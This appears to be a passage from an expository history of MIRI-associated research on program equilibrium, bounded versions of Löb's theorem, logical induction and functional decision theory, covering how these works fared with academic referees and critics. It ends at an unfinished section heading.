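| PrudentBot against FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The move an agent settles on is its actual move. The early levels represent imaginary situations in which PA, or PA with added consistency axioms, is inconsistent. A boxed statement that becomes false at one level stays false at all higher ones. Since two agents consider only finitely many boxed statements, their moves can change only finitely often. A move may stay the same for several levels and then change, as PrudentBot's does against CooperateBot, so the calculation can stop only when every boxed statement, including those inside other boxes, stays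 the same from one level to the next. Two co-authors, Mihály Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that does the calculation.

Barasz and colleagues proved that modal agents treat two opponents alike if Peano arithmetic proves that the opponents always make the same moves. The copy-checking program is therefore not a modal agent. For modal agents, the theorem makes precise the informal idea of robustness behind Caspar Oesterheld's simulating program.

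PrudentBot needs a test case such as DefectBot to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it. If it provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates back, so the agent can't distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot and must cooperate with both.

No program does best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes that program specifically. Barasz and colleagues looked for a weaker standard of optimality among modal agents and did not find one. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it rewards the behaviour PrudentBot avoids. Other agents cooperate only after a long chain of reasoning, and any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to cooperate with the slowest of them.

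### From LessWrong to an AAAI workshop

Vladimir Slepnev posed the puzzle in an early LessWrong post, *AI cooperation in practice*. Two programs have access to each other's code. Each searches all proofs up to some enormous length for a proof that they will both make the same move, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev wanted an argument that would work even for a human-made AI and an alien one with a different proof system. After four days of study, Slepnev had a tentative proof that the programs cooperate, but expected it to be wrong or incomplete.

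Several readers thought that the search would be circular and end in defection. Another asked, more usefully, whether all the proofs in Slepnev's argument would fit within the programs' length limit. Slepnev's wiki page of the same name, written under his forum name Cousin it, gives the argument in twelve steps with a length limit on each. The argument requires these limits to grow fast enough and to stay below the programs' own maximum, but the page does not calculate them.

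MIRI's *Robust Cooperation* (2014) traces the later history through interviews with contributors. Patrick LaVictoire, then a postdoctoral mathematician in Madison, was trying to formalise a decision theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In August 2012 Slepnev found a fatal flaw connected with Löb's theorem in LaVictoire's program, and LaVictoire repaired it the next month. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, participants simplified the program into the modal agents. Paul Christiano, then a graduate student at Berkeley, devised PrudentBot near the end of the workshop.

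LaVictoire announced the draft on LessWrong in June 2013. At another MIRI workshop that September, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran found that one of its claims, about agents that cooperate only after long reasoning, was harder to prove than LaVictoire had thought. The repaired proof became so long that LaVictoire took it out. In December, Benja Fallenstein noticed that the draft had not properly shown that modal agents' moves depend only on their modal formulas, and supplied the missing argument. The paper went online as a preprint in January 2014.

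That May, MIRI announced that a workshop on multiagent interaction at that year's AAAI conference had accepted a shortened version. LaVictoire and colleagues kept FairBot, PrudentBot and the proofs about them, but left out the general theory of modal agents and the obstacles to optimality. Only two of the six authors, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky, gave MIRI as their affiliation. Christiano worked at Berkeley, and the other three worked at technology companies.

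The longer paper appears never to have been published in a journal. Critch's 2019 article cites both versions and still lists the longer one as a preprint.

### Proofs of limited length

The 2014 agents can determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no real program can do. MIRI acknowledged in 2016 that some readers had objected to this and had doubted that all the results would hold for finite computations. Barasz and colleagues had tried to answer the objection in advance. They wrote that logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and that an interested reader could use them to construct finite versions of all the agents.

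In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, a post on his own website, Critch wrote that people had told him they expected the finite versions to work, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was suspicious because "sometimes, things are hard to write up because they're false". A FairBot that searches proofs of up to $k$ characters has the number $k$ in its own code, so any proof about the program has to mention $k$ too. Slepnev's reader had raised much the same difficulty. Critch wrote that the logician Pavel Pudlák's results on the lengths of proofs and some LessWrong posts did not quite cover this case, and that most of his work went into getting around the difficulty.

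Critch's preprint of 2016 contains two theorems. The first is a version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs. Let $\Box_n P$ mean that $P$ has a proof of at most $n$ characters. Let $p[k]$ be a statement about a number $k$, and $f$ a computable function that grows faster than the logarithm of $k$. Suppose that the formal system has one general proof that the implication

$$\Box_{f(k)}\,p[k] \to p[k]$$

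holds for every $k$ above some number $k_1$. Then, for some whole number $k_2$, it also has a general proof that $p[k]$ is true whenever $k$ exceeds $k_2$.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) restate the theorem in this form in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They assume that the length of a proof grows only in proportion when the system writes out and checks its steps. To apply the theorem to two identical FairBots, let $p[k]$ be the statement that they cooperate when their limit is $k$, and let $f(k) = k$. The FairBots' code guarantees the implication, so they cooperate whenever $k$ is large enough.

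For large enough $k$, the proof fits within the limit because its length grows only logarithmically with $k$. One general argument covers every $k$, and the proof for a particular FairBot only adds that FairBot's limit. One million has seven digits and one billion has ten, so raising the limit from a million to a billion makes the proof only slightly longer, while the limit itself grows a thousandfold.

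Critch's second theorem is a criterion for cooperation between programs that need not be alike. Roughly, a program is "$G$-fair" if it cooperates whenever a proof of at most

$$k + G(\ell)$$

characters shows that its opponent will cooperate. Here $\ell$ is the length of the opponent's code, and $G$ is an allowance that grows with it. Without the allowance, a program might lack room even to write down a long opponent's code, let alone prove anything about it. Any two $G$-fair programs cooperate once both of their limits are above some threshold, even if one limit is far larger than the other. Programs that cooperate only when they find such a proof are also safe from exploitation.

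### The price of a limit

When proof length is limited, the outcome depends on the limit. A program that can write only 10 characters cannot prove even that DefectBot defects. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample for that proof in any reasonable proof system. Critch's theorems guarantee that a threshold for mutual cooperation exists, but they give no usable figure for it.

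Searching is a bigger problem than storage. The programs in the proofs try every string of characters in alphabetical order. An alphabet of 64 characters gives more than $10^{180}$ strings of length 100, and a real proof would be much longer. Oesterheld has argued that his simulation-based programs need far less computation. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so two programs that try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. Someone would still have to supply that proof, or a search method good enough to find it. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem whether two such programs, written for an existing proof assistant, could cooperate on an ordinary computer.

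Time limits have led real contestants to use cruder methods. Filan entered a tournament for short JavaScript programs that could read each other's code and were disqualified if they ran for too long. As in the earlier LessWrong tournament, many entrants searched the opponent's code for telltale text.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's program cooperates with certainty against an opponent that also cooperates with certainty, so Löb's theorem applies again when a FairBot faces it.

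Critch's work covers FairBot and the other $G$-fair programs, so it only partly supports the 2014 claim that all the agents have finite versions. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still considered it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough for every modal agent, though they thought the approach highly promising.

### An objection to the preprint

In July 2016 the mathematician Patrick Stevens objected to the fourth version of Critch's preprint. In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb’s Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might well be true but doubted that it could be applied to real programs. The axioms of PA describe the ordinary whole numbers, but they also fit other structures with additional "non-standard" numbers larger than every ordinary one. A program reasoning in PA cannot determine which structure it is working with. If the threshold in Critch's theorem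 were a non-standard number, two FairBots would need a limit larger than any real program could have, so in practice they would never cooperate.

The later statement of the theorem resolves this objection. Critch and colleagues cite the journal version and specify that $k_2$ is a natural number, chosen outside the formal system. The system then proves $p[k]$ for every $k$ above that number. Anything the system proves is true in every structure that fits the axioms, including the ordinary whole numbers, so FairBots with a large enough finite limit cooperate.

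The objection was probably mistaken about the preprint as well. In the formula that Stevens quotes, the threshold is outside the part that the system has to prove. Stevens moved it into a non-standard structure by reinterpreting the whole theorem there. Even if PA proved only that some threshold exists, that statement would be true of the ordinary numbers as long as PA proves only true things, so an ordinary threshold would exist. The practical worry is that an ordinary number can still be far too large for any computer.

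### The journal article

*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019) presented both theorems in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. The article went online on 2 April 2019, about three years after the preprint. Its full title puts the result in logic before the cooperation criterion for "open-source game theory". In the abstract, Critch recommends the logic result for two uses that require no interest in AI alignment: formal verification software and theorem provers, which also have limited resources.

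The rationalist community produced the work that this outside journal published. Slepnev had worked out the basic argument on LessWrong, and MIRI's workshop had developed the agents. Critch was a MIRI research fellow when he wrote the preprint, and the article lists MIRI as his affiliation. Outsiders contributed the older mathematics, by Löb, Pudlák and others, and the journal provided review and readers.

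Unlike the 2014 papers, Critch's article gave logicians a proof of a new version of a known theorem. LaVictoire and colleagues had applied the existing theorem to a new kind of game, and a logician could regard that application as easy once someone had thought of it.

### Surprising outcomes

By 2022 Critch was at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he wrote *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* with Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell. They wanted to show game theorists that even a single game between two fully specified programs can have an outcome few people expect.

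They renamed FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and compared it with its mirror image, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other if the limit on proof length is large enough, even though CUPOD seems nicer than DUPOC because it never takes advantage of a cooperator, while DUPOC sometimes may. The CUPODs defect if there is a short proof that they defect, and the bounded version of Löb's theorem turns this conditional into a proof that they defect.

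Critch and colleagues asked a total of around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do against each other, and gave them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95% guessed that the programs would run out of proofs and defect, the same mistake Slepnev's readers had made on LessWrong.

Another program, CIMCIC, looks for a proof of a weaker statement, that *if* it cooperates, its opponent will cooperate too. Two CIMCICs cooperate with each other, though they might seem stuck because each cooperates only if the other does. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other.

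The results also hold for programs that make random choices. Suppose a program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with probability at least $q$, and cooperates with probability $q$ if it finds one. For any $q$ of at least 0.5, two such programs with large enough proof-search limits both cooperate with probability at least $2q - 1$, or $q^2$ if their random choices are independent. At $q = 0.95$, these values are 0.90 and 0.9025.

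The outcome when DUPOC meets CUPOD is still an open problem, one of ten in the paper. Critch and colleagues conjecture that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. The obvious argument from symmetry fails because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them in the proof checker.

They also suggest applying the theory to human institutions. Two companies could inspect each other's policies and sign a statement predicting that both will cooperate. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, the statement is self-fulfilling and needs no enforcement. This is an analogy and not a consequence of the theorems, since companies do not follow their rules as exactly as programs do. Barasz and colleagues had been more cautious in 2014, when they wrote that applying their results to governments or corporations would not be straightforward.

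According to a footnote in the paper, several earlier reviewers of the draft thought that results of this kind work only for programs written in specially invented languages, as Moshe Tennenholtz's programs were. Critch and colleagues replied that their proofs apply to programs in any language, and added that whether this seems obvious depends heavily on the reader.

### Cooperation without Löb's theorem

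Critch and colleagues found the usual proof of Löb's theorem unsatisfying because the sentence $\Psi$ it uses has no clear connection to what the programs are doing. They asked whether a proof could refer directly to itself instead. Later forum posts changed what the programs try to prove, so that cooperation follows without Löb's theorem.

In the simplest version, the second program is an ordinary FairBot, and the first searches for a proof of "if it is provable that I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Let $A$ again mean that the first program cooperates, and $B$ that the second does.

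1. PA proves $\Box A \to B$ by reading FairBot's code.
2. Line 1 is therefore provable, and it is exactly the statement that the first program is looking for. So the first program cooperates, and PA proves $A$.
3. Since $A$ is provable, FairBot cooperates too.

The first program can break the deadlock without circular reasoning because it has to determine only how FairBot would respond to a proof of its cooperation, not whether FairBot will cooperate.

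The method extends to three or more programs if each looks for a proof that all the others will cooperate if its own cooperation is provable. A group can also hand the decision to a single shared procedure, which acts only if it can verify that acting will make everyone cooperate. This simplifies the logic, but the members have to trust the procedure.

These constructions are easier to follow than the FairBot proof, but they may be less independent of Löb's theorem than they look, since a very similar argument proves the theorem itself. Critch had proved the FairBot result for proofs of limited length, but forum contributors had only sketched how these constructions might work in that case.

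## Logical induction and functional decision theory before academic referees

FairBot relies on finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need something less rigid, such as a probability that the program will cooperate, before it finds any proof. MIRI's method for assigning such probabilities is logical induction. MIRI's other well-known proposal, functional decision theory (FDT), concerns how to choose when others can predict the choice. Referees accepted a shortened paper on logical induction and a jointly written paper on FDT, but neither of MIRI's main manuscripts on these subjects appears to have been published in a journal.

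### Uncertainty about mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why someone might not know what a computer is about to print. The input may depend on a coin toss the person did not see. Or the person may know the input and the program but not have had time to work out the answer. More thinking helps only in the second case.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows logically from any other, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of this digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it. I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950.

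Scott Garrabrant of MIRI had already found one method that is consistent with known logical links between statements and another that detects statistical patterns among them. The obvious versions of the two methods were incompatible, but logical induction is consistent with the links and also detects the patterns.

### A market in theorems

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell at those prices.

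A "world" labels every statement true or false. It is plausible on a given day if its labels agree with everything on the prover's list and obey the simple rules for "and", "or" and "not". Let $T_i$ be a trader's purchases and sales on day $i$, including the cash involved, and let $W$ of a set of holdings be their value in world $W$. The trader exploits the market if the set

$$\Big\{\, W\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

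has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a bounded loss for an unbounded gain. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can do this. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose a strategy on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

Suppose a reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. The prover lists the statement on day 10.

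| Day | Trader's worst plausible net worth | Trader's best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −\$0.50 | +\$0.50 |
| 9 | −\$4.50 | +\$4.50 |
| 10 | +\$5 | +\$5 |
| 1,000 | +\$500 | +\$500 |

Until day 10, the worlds in which the statement is false are still plausible, and the trader could lose everything spent so far. From day 10 on, every share is certain to be worth \$1. The trader never risks more than \$5 and gains another 50 cents every day, so this reasoner is not a logical inductor. To stop the losses, it has to raise the price towards \$1.

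Traders can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true, but can never show which. A trader who buys 10 shares in each, at 20 and 30 cents, pays \$5 for shares worth at least \$10. Most methods for pooling expert opinion need experts who make predictions, but here a trader can correct inconsistent prices without having any opinion on the subject.

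*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains why the definition uses plausible worlds. A simpler market that paid out only when someone proved a statement would measure whether the statement is provable rather than whether it is true. With plausible worlds, a statement that can never be proved can still keep a price above zero, and the prices of a statement and its negation can add up to \$1.

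The market can include statements about itself, such as "my price today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would satisfy them. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader who goes from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Reflective oracles avoid similar contradictions by randomising.

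### What the criterion implies

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that they or earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their method to have only two of them: a computer can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. Ten more follow from these two, and many of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

- Every price settles down. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents on each swing. The final prices obey the laws of probability, and every theorem ends up at \$1.
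- The market gets ahead of the prover. Suppose a fast procedure produces an endless series of provable statements, one a day, whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on. The price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ still approaches \$1. Otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements at a discount and waiting for the proofs.
- The market learns frequencies. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

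Garrabrant and colleagues compare the second of these results to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of Ramanujan's unproved formulas, he had reason to believe the next one before checking it.

"Logical Induction" also proves that the market's final probability for any string of bits is at least some fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it. The market gives positive probability to some infinite sequences to which Solomonoff's prior gives zero probability.

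Some of the other properties cannot be achieved. For example, no reasoner that a computer can run can always become certain of a general claim after seeing every instance of it and also end up with consistent beliefs, even though such certainty seems reasonable.

### The cost of running it

The paper's algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, considering more of them each day. It gives each trader a budget to limit its losses and combines them into one large trader, giving less weight to those later on the list. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most a tiny amount that day. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too, and these prices prevent that.

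Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". They give no figure because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. There is no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a theorem. If a program could calculate this time for every theorem and every level of confidence, it could identify every unprovable statement by checking whether the inductor was still not confident of it after that time. No program can identify every unprovable statement.

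The algorithm also has no way to select which statements to work on, and a user who wanted a probability for Goldbach's conjecture could not direct it to related statements. Garrabrant and colleagues say they did not intend it for practical use. They compare it to Solomonoff's predictor, which no computer can run but which resembles many practical methods of combining predictions.

### From 130 pages to a conference paper

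MIRI released the manuscript in September 2016. In his blog post *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it "a major 130-page paper" on a question his readers had often raised. MIRI staff said publicly that year that they were submitting it to journals.

A short version appeared in 2017 at TARK, where Lance Fortnow had presented his work on program equilibrium. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) states the criterion, the main theorem and a selection of properties. The referees accepted it without the proofs or the construction of the algorithm, which it leaves to the preprint for lack of space.

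The new title suited the audience. TARK covers epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, and logicians in that field have long worried about "logical omniscience", the unrealistic assumption that people know everything that follows from what they know. The short version compares logical induction with those logicians' models of people who are not logically omniscient.

No journal appears to have published the full paper, and MIRI does not seem to have said whether journals rejected it or MIRI stopped submitting it. Its length was probably an obstacle, since a referee would have had to check about fifty pages of appendices as well as the main text.

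Academics have used the result anyway. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also published by TARK, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a related theory for agents that make decisions as well as predictions. Their agents face a series of decision problems, such as bets on remote digits of π or games against one another. Roughly, an agent has to keep testing every efficient hypothesis about how to earn a high reward, and to follow those that yield the rewards they predict. The paper also proves a folk theorem about which strategies such agents can settle on when they play against each other. Demski worked at MIRI, and Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon.

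### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In it, an agent can take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one containing \$1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put \$1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

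Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. An agent who takes one box can expect

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

dollars, and an agent who takes both can expect

$$0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

EDT therefore recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects. The predictor has already left, and taking both boxes yields \$1,000 more whatever she put in the opaque box, so CDT recommends taking both. Its followers usually leave with \$1,000.

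EDT does worse in another standard problem, in which smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion in an artery causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An agent who enjoys smoking cannot get rid of the lesion by abstaining, so CDT recommends smoking. EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Some philosophers have refined EDT so that it recommends smoking, but the refined version also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

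### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) that an agent should take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem. They treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function that others may also compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. Likewise, an accurate predictor's model of an agent gives the same answer as the agent. The lesion contains no such model, so its effects do not depend on what the agent decides.

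The agent should ask which output of the function would lead to the best outcome, given everything that depends on that output. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the rule is to pick the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". Let $a$ be an action, $U$ the agent's utility and $f$ its decision function, and let "do" stand for an intervention like those in causal graphs. The three theories then maximise different quantities:

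| Theory | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| EDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$ |
| CDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(a)]$ |
| FDT | $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \mathrm{do}(f = a)]$ |

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem differ even by CDT's standards. Suppose a CDT agent could bind itself to take only one box before the predictor makes her prediction. It would accept, because binding itself would cause the predictor to fill the box. The same agent would refuse an offer to bind itself not to smoke, because this would have no effect on the lesion.

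FDT differs from both CDT and EDT if the boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent can see \$1,000 in one box and \$1,000,000 in the other. CDT recommends taking both. So does EDT, because the visible contents already reveal the prediction. FDT recommends leaving the \$1,000. Agents that follow FDT nearly always find the \$1,000,000, while those that follow CDT or EDT nearly always find that box empty.

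| | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |

Defenders of CDT, such as James Joyce, reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrational people. One could also invent a predictor who rewards anyone who picks the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor would reward a way of reasoning, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

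The largest gap in functional decision theory is how to reason with the expression $\mathrm{do}(f = a)$. A mathematical function has only one output for a given input. Supposing that it had another is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336, and Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to reason from such an assumption. Logical induction does not close this gap, though it is a natural place to look for help. In 1993, before the proof of Fermat's last theorem, mathematicians could sensibly say what would follow if the theorem were false. A logical inductor must also allow for both possibilities until a proof is available to it. But Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that its beliefs about the false possibility would be reasonable, and in the long run it gives that possibility a probability of zero.

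### The paper that a journal accepted

Soares and Levinstein presented their paper on FDT at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle in May 2017, five months before the preprint by Yudkowsky and Soares. Ben Levinstein was an academic decision theorist at Rutgers and the University of Illinois. MIRI reported in November 2019 that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal, had accepted a revised version of the paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*. It appeared in May 2020 with Levinstein as first author.

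The title refers to a problem philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. A traveller in Damascus learns that Death will come tomorrow to whichever city Death has predicted the traveller will be in. The traveller can stay, or pay to flee to Aleppo. CDT has no stable recommendation, because the more the traveller expects to stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. According to FDT, Death's prediction will match the decision either way, so the traveller should stay and save the fare.

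A newer problem, XOR blackmail, is meant as a counterexample to EDT. A homeowner fears a termite infestation that would cost \$1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether there are termites and sends a letter asking for \$1,000 in only two cases: there are termites and the owner will not pay, or there are no termites and the owner will pay. Once the letter arrives, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites, so EDT recommends paying. But paying does not change whether there are termites. Owners who would refuse get the letter only when they have termites, and they keep their \$1,000. FDT and CDT both recommend refusing.

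Both papers are about thirty pages long and present FDT as new, but they open differently. Yudkowsky and Soares introduce an "entirely new decision theory" that, they say, settles several longstanding questions and makes agents better off more reliably than its rivals. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) begins with counterexamples to the leading theories and then offers FDT as a way to deal with them. Its 2017 abstract called those counterexamples "fatal", but the abstract on the journal's website omits the word.

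### A referee's account

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, publicly describes refereeing the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares. He received it after an earlier round of revisions and recommended that the journal let them resubmit it with major changes, but the editors rejected it.

Schwarz complained that the paper confused two questions. Suppose an agent faces transparent boxes and the larger prize is missing. The first question is what the agent would get by taking only the empty box, and in ordinary English the answer is nothing. The second is what that box would probably contain if FDT recommended taking one box, and the answer is a million dollars. FDT relies on the second question, but much of the paper was worded as if the theory relied on the first. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to drop their claims about what would happen if the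 agent acted differently and to define the theory entirely by what would happen if FDT gave a different output.

That change would not remove the difficulty with impossible assumptions. When mathematicians assume something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. By that standard, if FDT gave a different output, the box would be both full and empty. Schwarz also asked whether FDT's outputs for other problems would stay the same if its output for one problem were different. If not, an agent might choose an action because a different action would be useful somewhere else.

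Yudkowsky and Soares had borrowed a representation theorem from Joyce, the type of theorem which shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain basic conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Schwarz doubted that this one applied to FDT. It requires consistent probabilities, and assuming something impossible seems to make them inconsistent. It also requires that an agent who supposes it will do something be certain, under that supposition, of doing it. But FDT favours refusing to pay blackmail partly because the blackmailer would then probably never make a threat, so the agent would have nothing to refuse.

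Schwarz also complained that the paper did not mention Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" or David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which resemble FDT. The preprint does list a later work by Gauthier among similar ideas. Schwarz added that the paper ignored nearly every detailed version of CDT and treated verdicts that CDT's defenders accept as if everyone agreed they were mistakes.

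According to Schwarz, a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first requirement. He denied that the editors had rejected it because its authors were outsiders, and noted that top philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought further major revisions could probably have made it publishable.

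FDT itself did not prevent publication, since a leading journal published "Cheating Death in Damascus", which defends it. This supports the account to some extent, but the papers went to different referees and perhaps different journals, so the comparison cannot show how much Levinstein's involvement or the different framing mattered.

### Blackmail and a bomb

Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer \$1, and knows that the situation will never recur. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz finds this insane, since the blackmail has already happened, but admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. A designer who wants an agent that resists blackmail could instead build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying.

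In another of Schwarz's cases, having children would make a person miserable, but the person would rather be miserable than not exist. The person's father faced the same choice and probably followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the person would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them. CDT followers in this position lead happier lives.

A commenter replied that some of these cases are impossible if the predictions are perfect, because a blackmailer who predicts perfectly would never threaten someone who was going to refuse. Schwarz answered that the cases involve imperfect predictors. A reader on LessWrong argued that a person who seems to be facing blackmail might be only a hypothetical version in the blackmailer's calculations, in which case refusing prevents the threat. Schwarz was unpersuaded because he thought people can be sure they are real.

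The philosopher William MacAskill posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong in 2019. In its main example, the last person alive must take one of two boxes. FDT recommends Left, which is free but contains a bomb that will burn the person to death, over Right, which is empty and costs \$100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the person would take Right, and she left a note saying so.

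MacAskill argues that any sensible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the best one. FDT violates this principle. Before the prediction, however, FDT's policy of taking Left looks better. Taking Right costs \$100 every time, while taking Left is fatal once in $10^{24}$ cases, so Left is cheaper on average unless the person values survival at more than $10^{26}$ dollars.

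Demski replied that a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it, so that one can judge policies by how well they do across all the ways things could have gone. By that standard Left is correct. Demski added that FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for several theories. Demski said the standard is more exact in updateless decision theory, an older relative, where the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Another commenter thought a version of the bomb argument succeeds against updateless decision theory, at least when applied to humans.

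FDT's defenders point out that following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the bettor wins \$2 or owes \$1, but she pays winners only if she predicts that they would have paid after losing. Someone who would pay after losing gains 50 cents a bet on average. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after a loss, so the predictor never pays them after a win.

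These exchanges are mostly about whether to judge an action by what the agent now knows or by the policy it belongs to. MacAskill suggests doing both, so that under CDT it could be right to become the sort of person who cooperates but still a mistake to cooperate.

Another of MacAskill's objections applies even if FDT's standard is right. His example is a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign in front of every positive answer and omits it from every negative one. It might be computing something different from an ordinary calculator, or doing the same sums in a notation where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill sees no fact that determines which. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's decision function, and FDT gives no definite advice. A predictor might also not model the agent at all, and instead rely on a tendency of Scots to take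 one box and the English to take both. FDT would then seem to recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. Demski replied that such problems also affect other theories when the agent is a computer program, and that FDT at least confronts them. His reply is fair, but it does not explain when two processes count as the same function.

### Academic work since 2021

Causality researchers have tried to define FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses Kenton and colleagues' two-layer graphs of variables and mechanisms to model CDT as an intervention on the decision and FDT as an intervention on the decision rule. If a twin's rule follows logically from the agent's own, an arrow joins the two rules, and changing the agent's rule changes the twin's. This gives FDT a precise formula once the graph is drawn. The formula does not explain how an agent could discover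 the logical arrows, and the paper concludes that FDT has an "epistemic problem" that only something like a formal theory of logical causality could solve. This appears to be the decision theory paper that the Causal Incentives Working Group lists without a venue.

The rejected manuscript has also had academic readers. Schwarz cited it in a later post, alongside an undated paper by Fisher and journal articles by Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) cites it among the standard works on Newcomb's problem.

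Levinstein and Soares's paper still drew objections after it was published. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) criticises them for asserting, without a formal argument, that EDT is right and CDT wrong about Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus. It makes the same complaint about Joyce, who said only that he was convinced that CDT is right about Newcomb's problem.

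## MIRI's publication policy and outside reviews of its work

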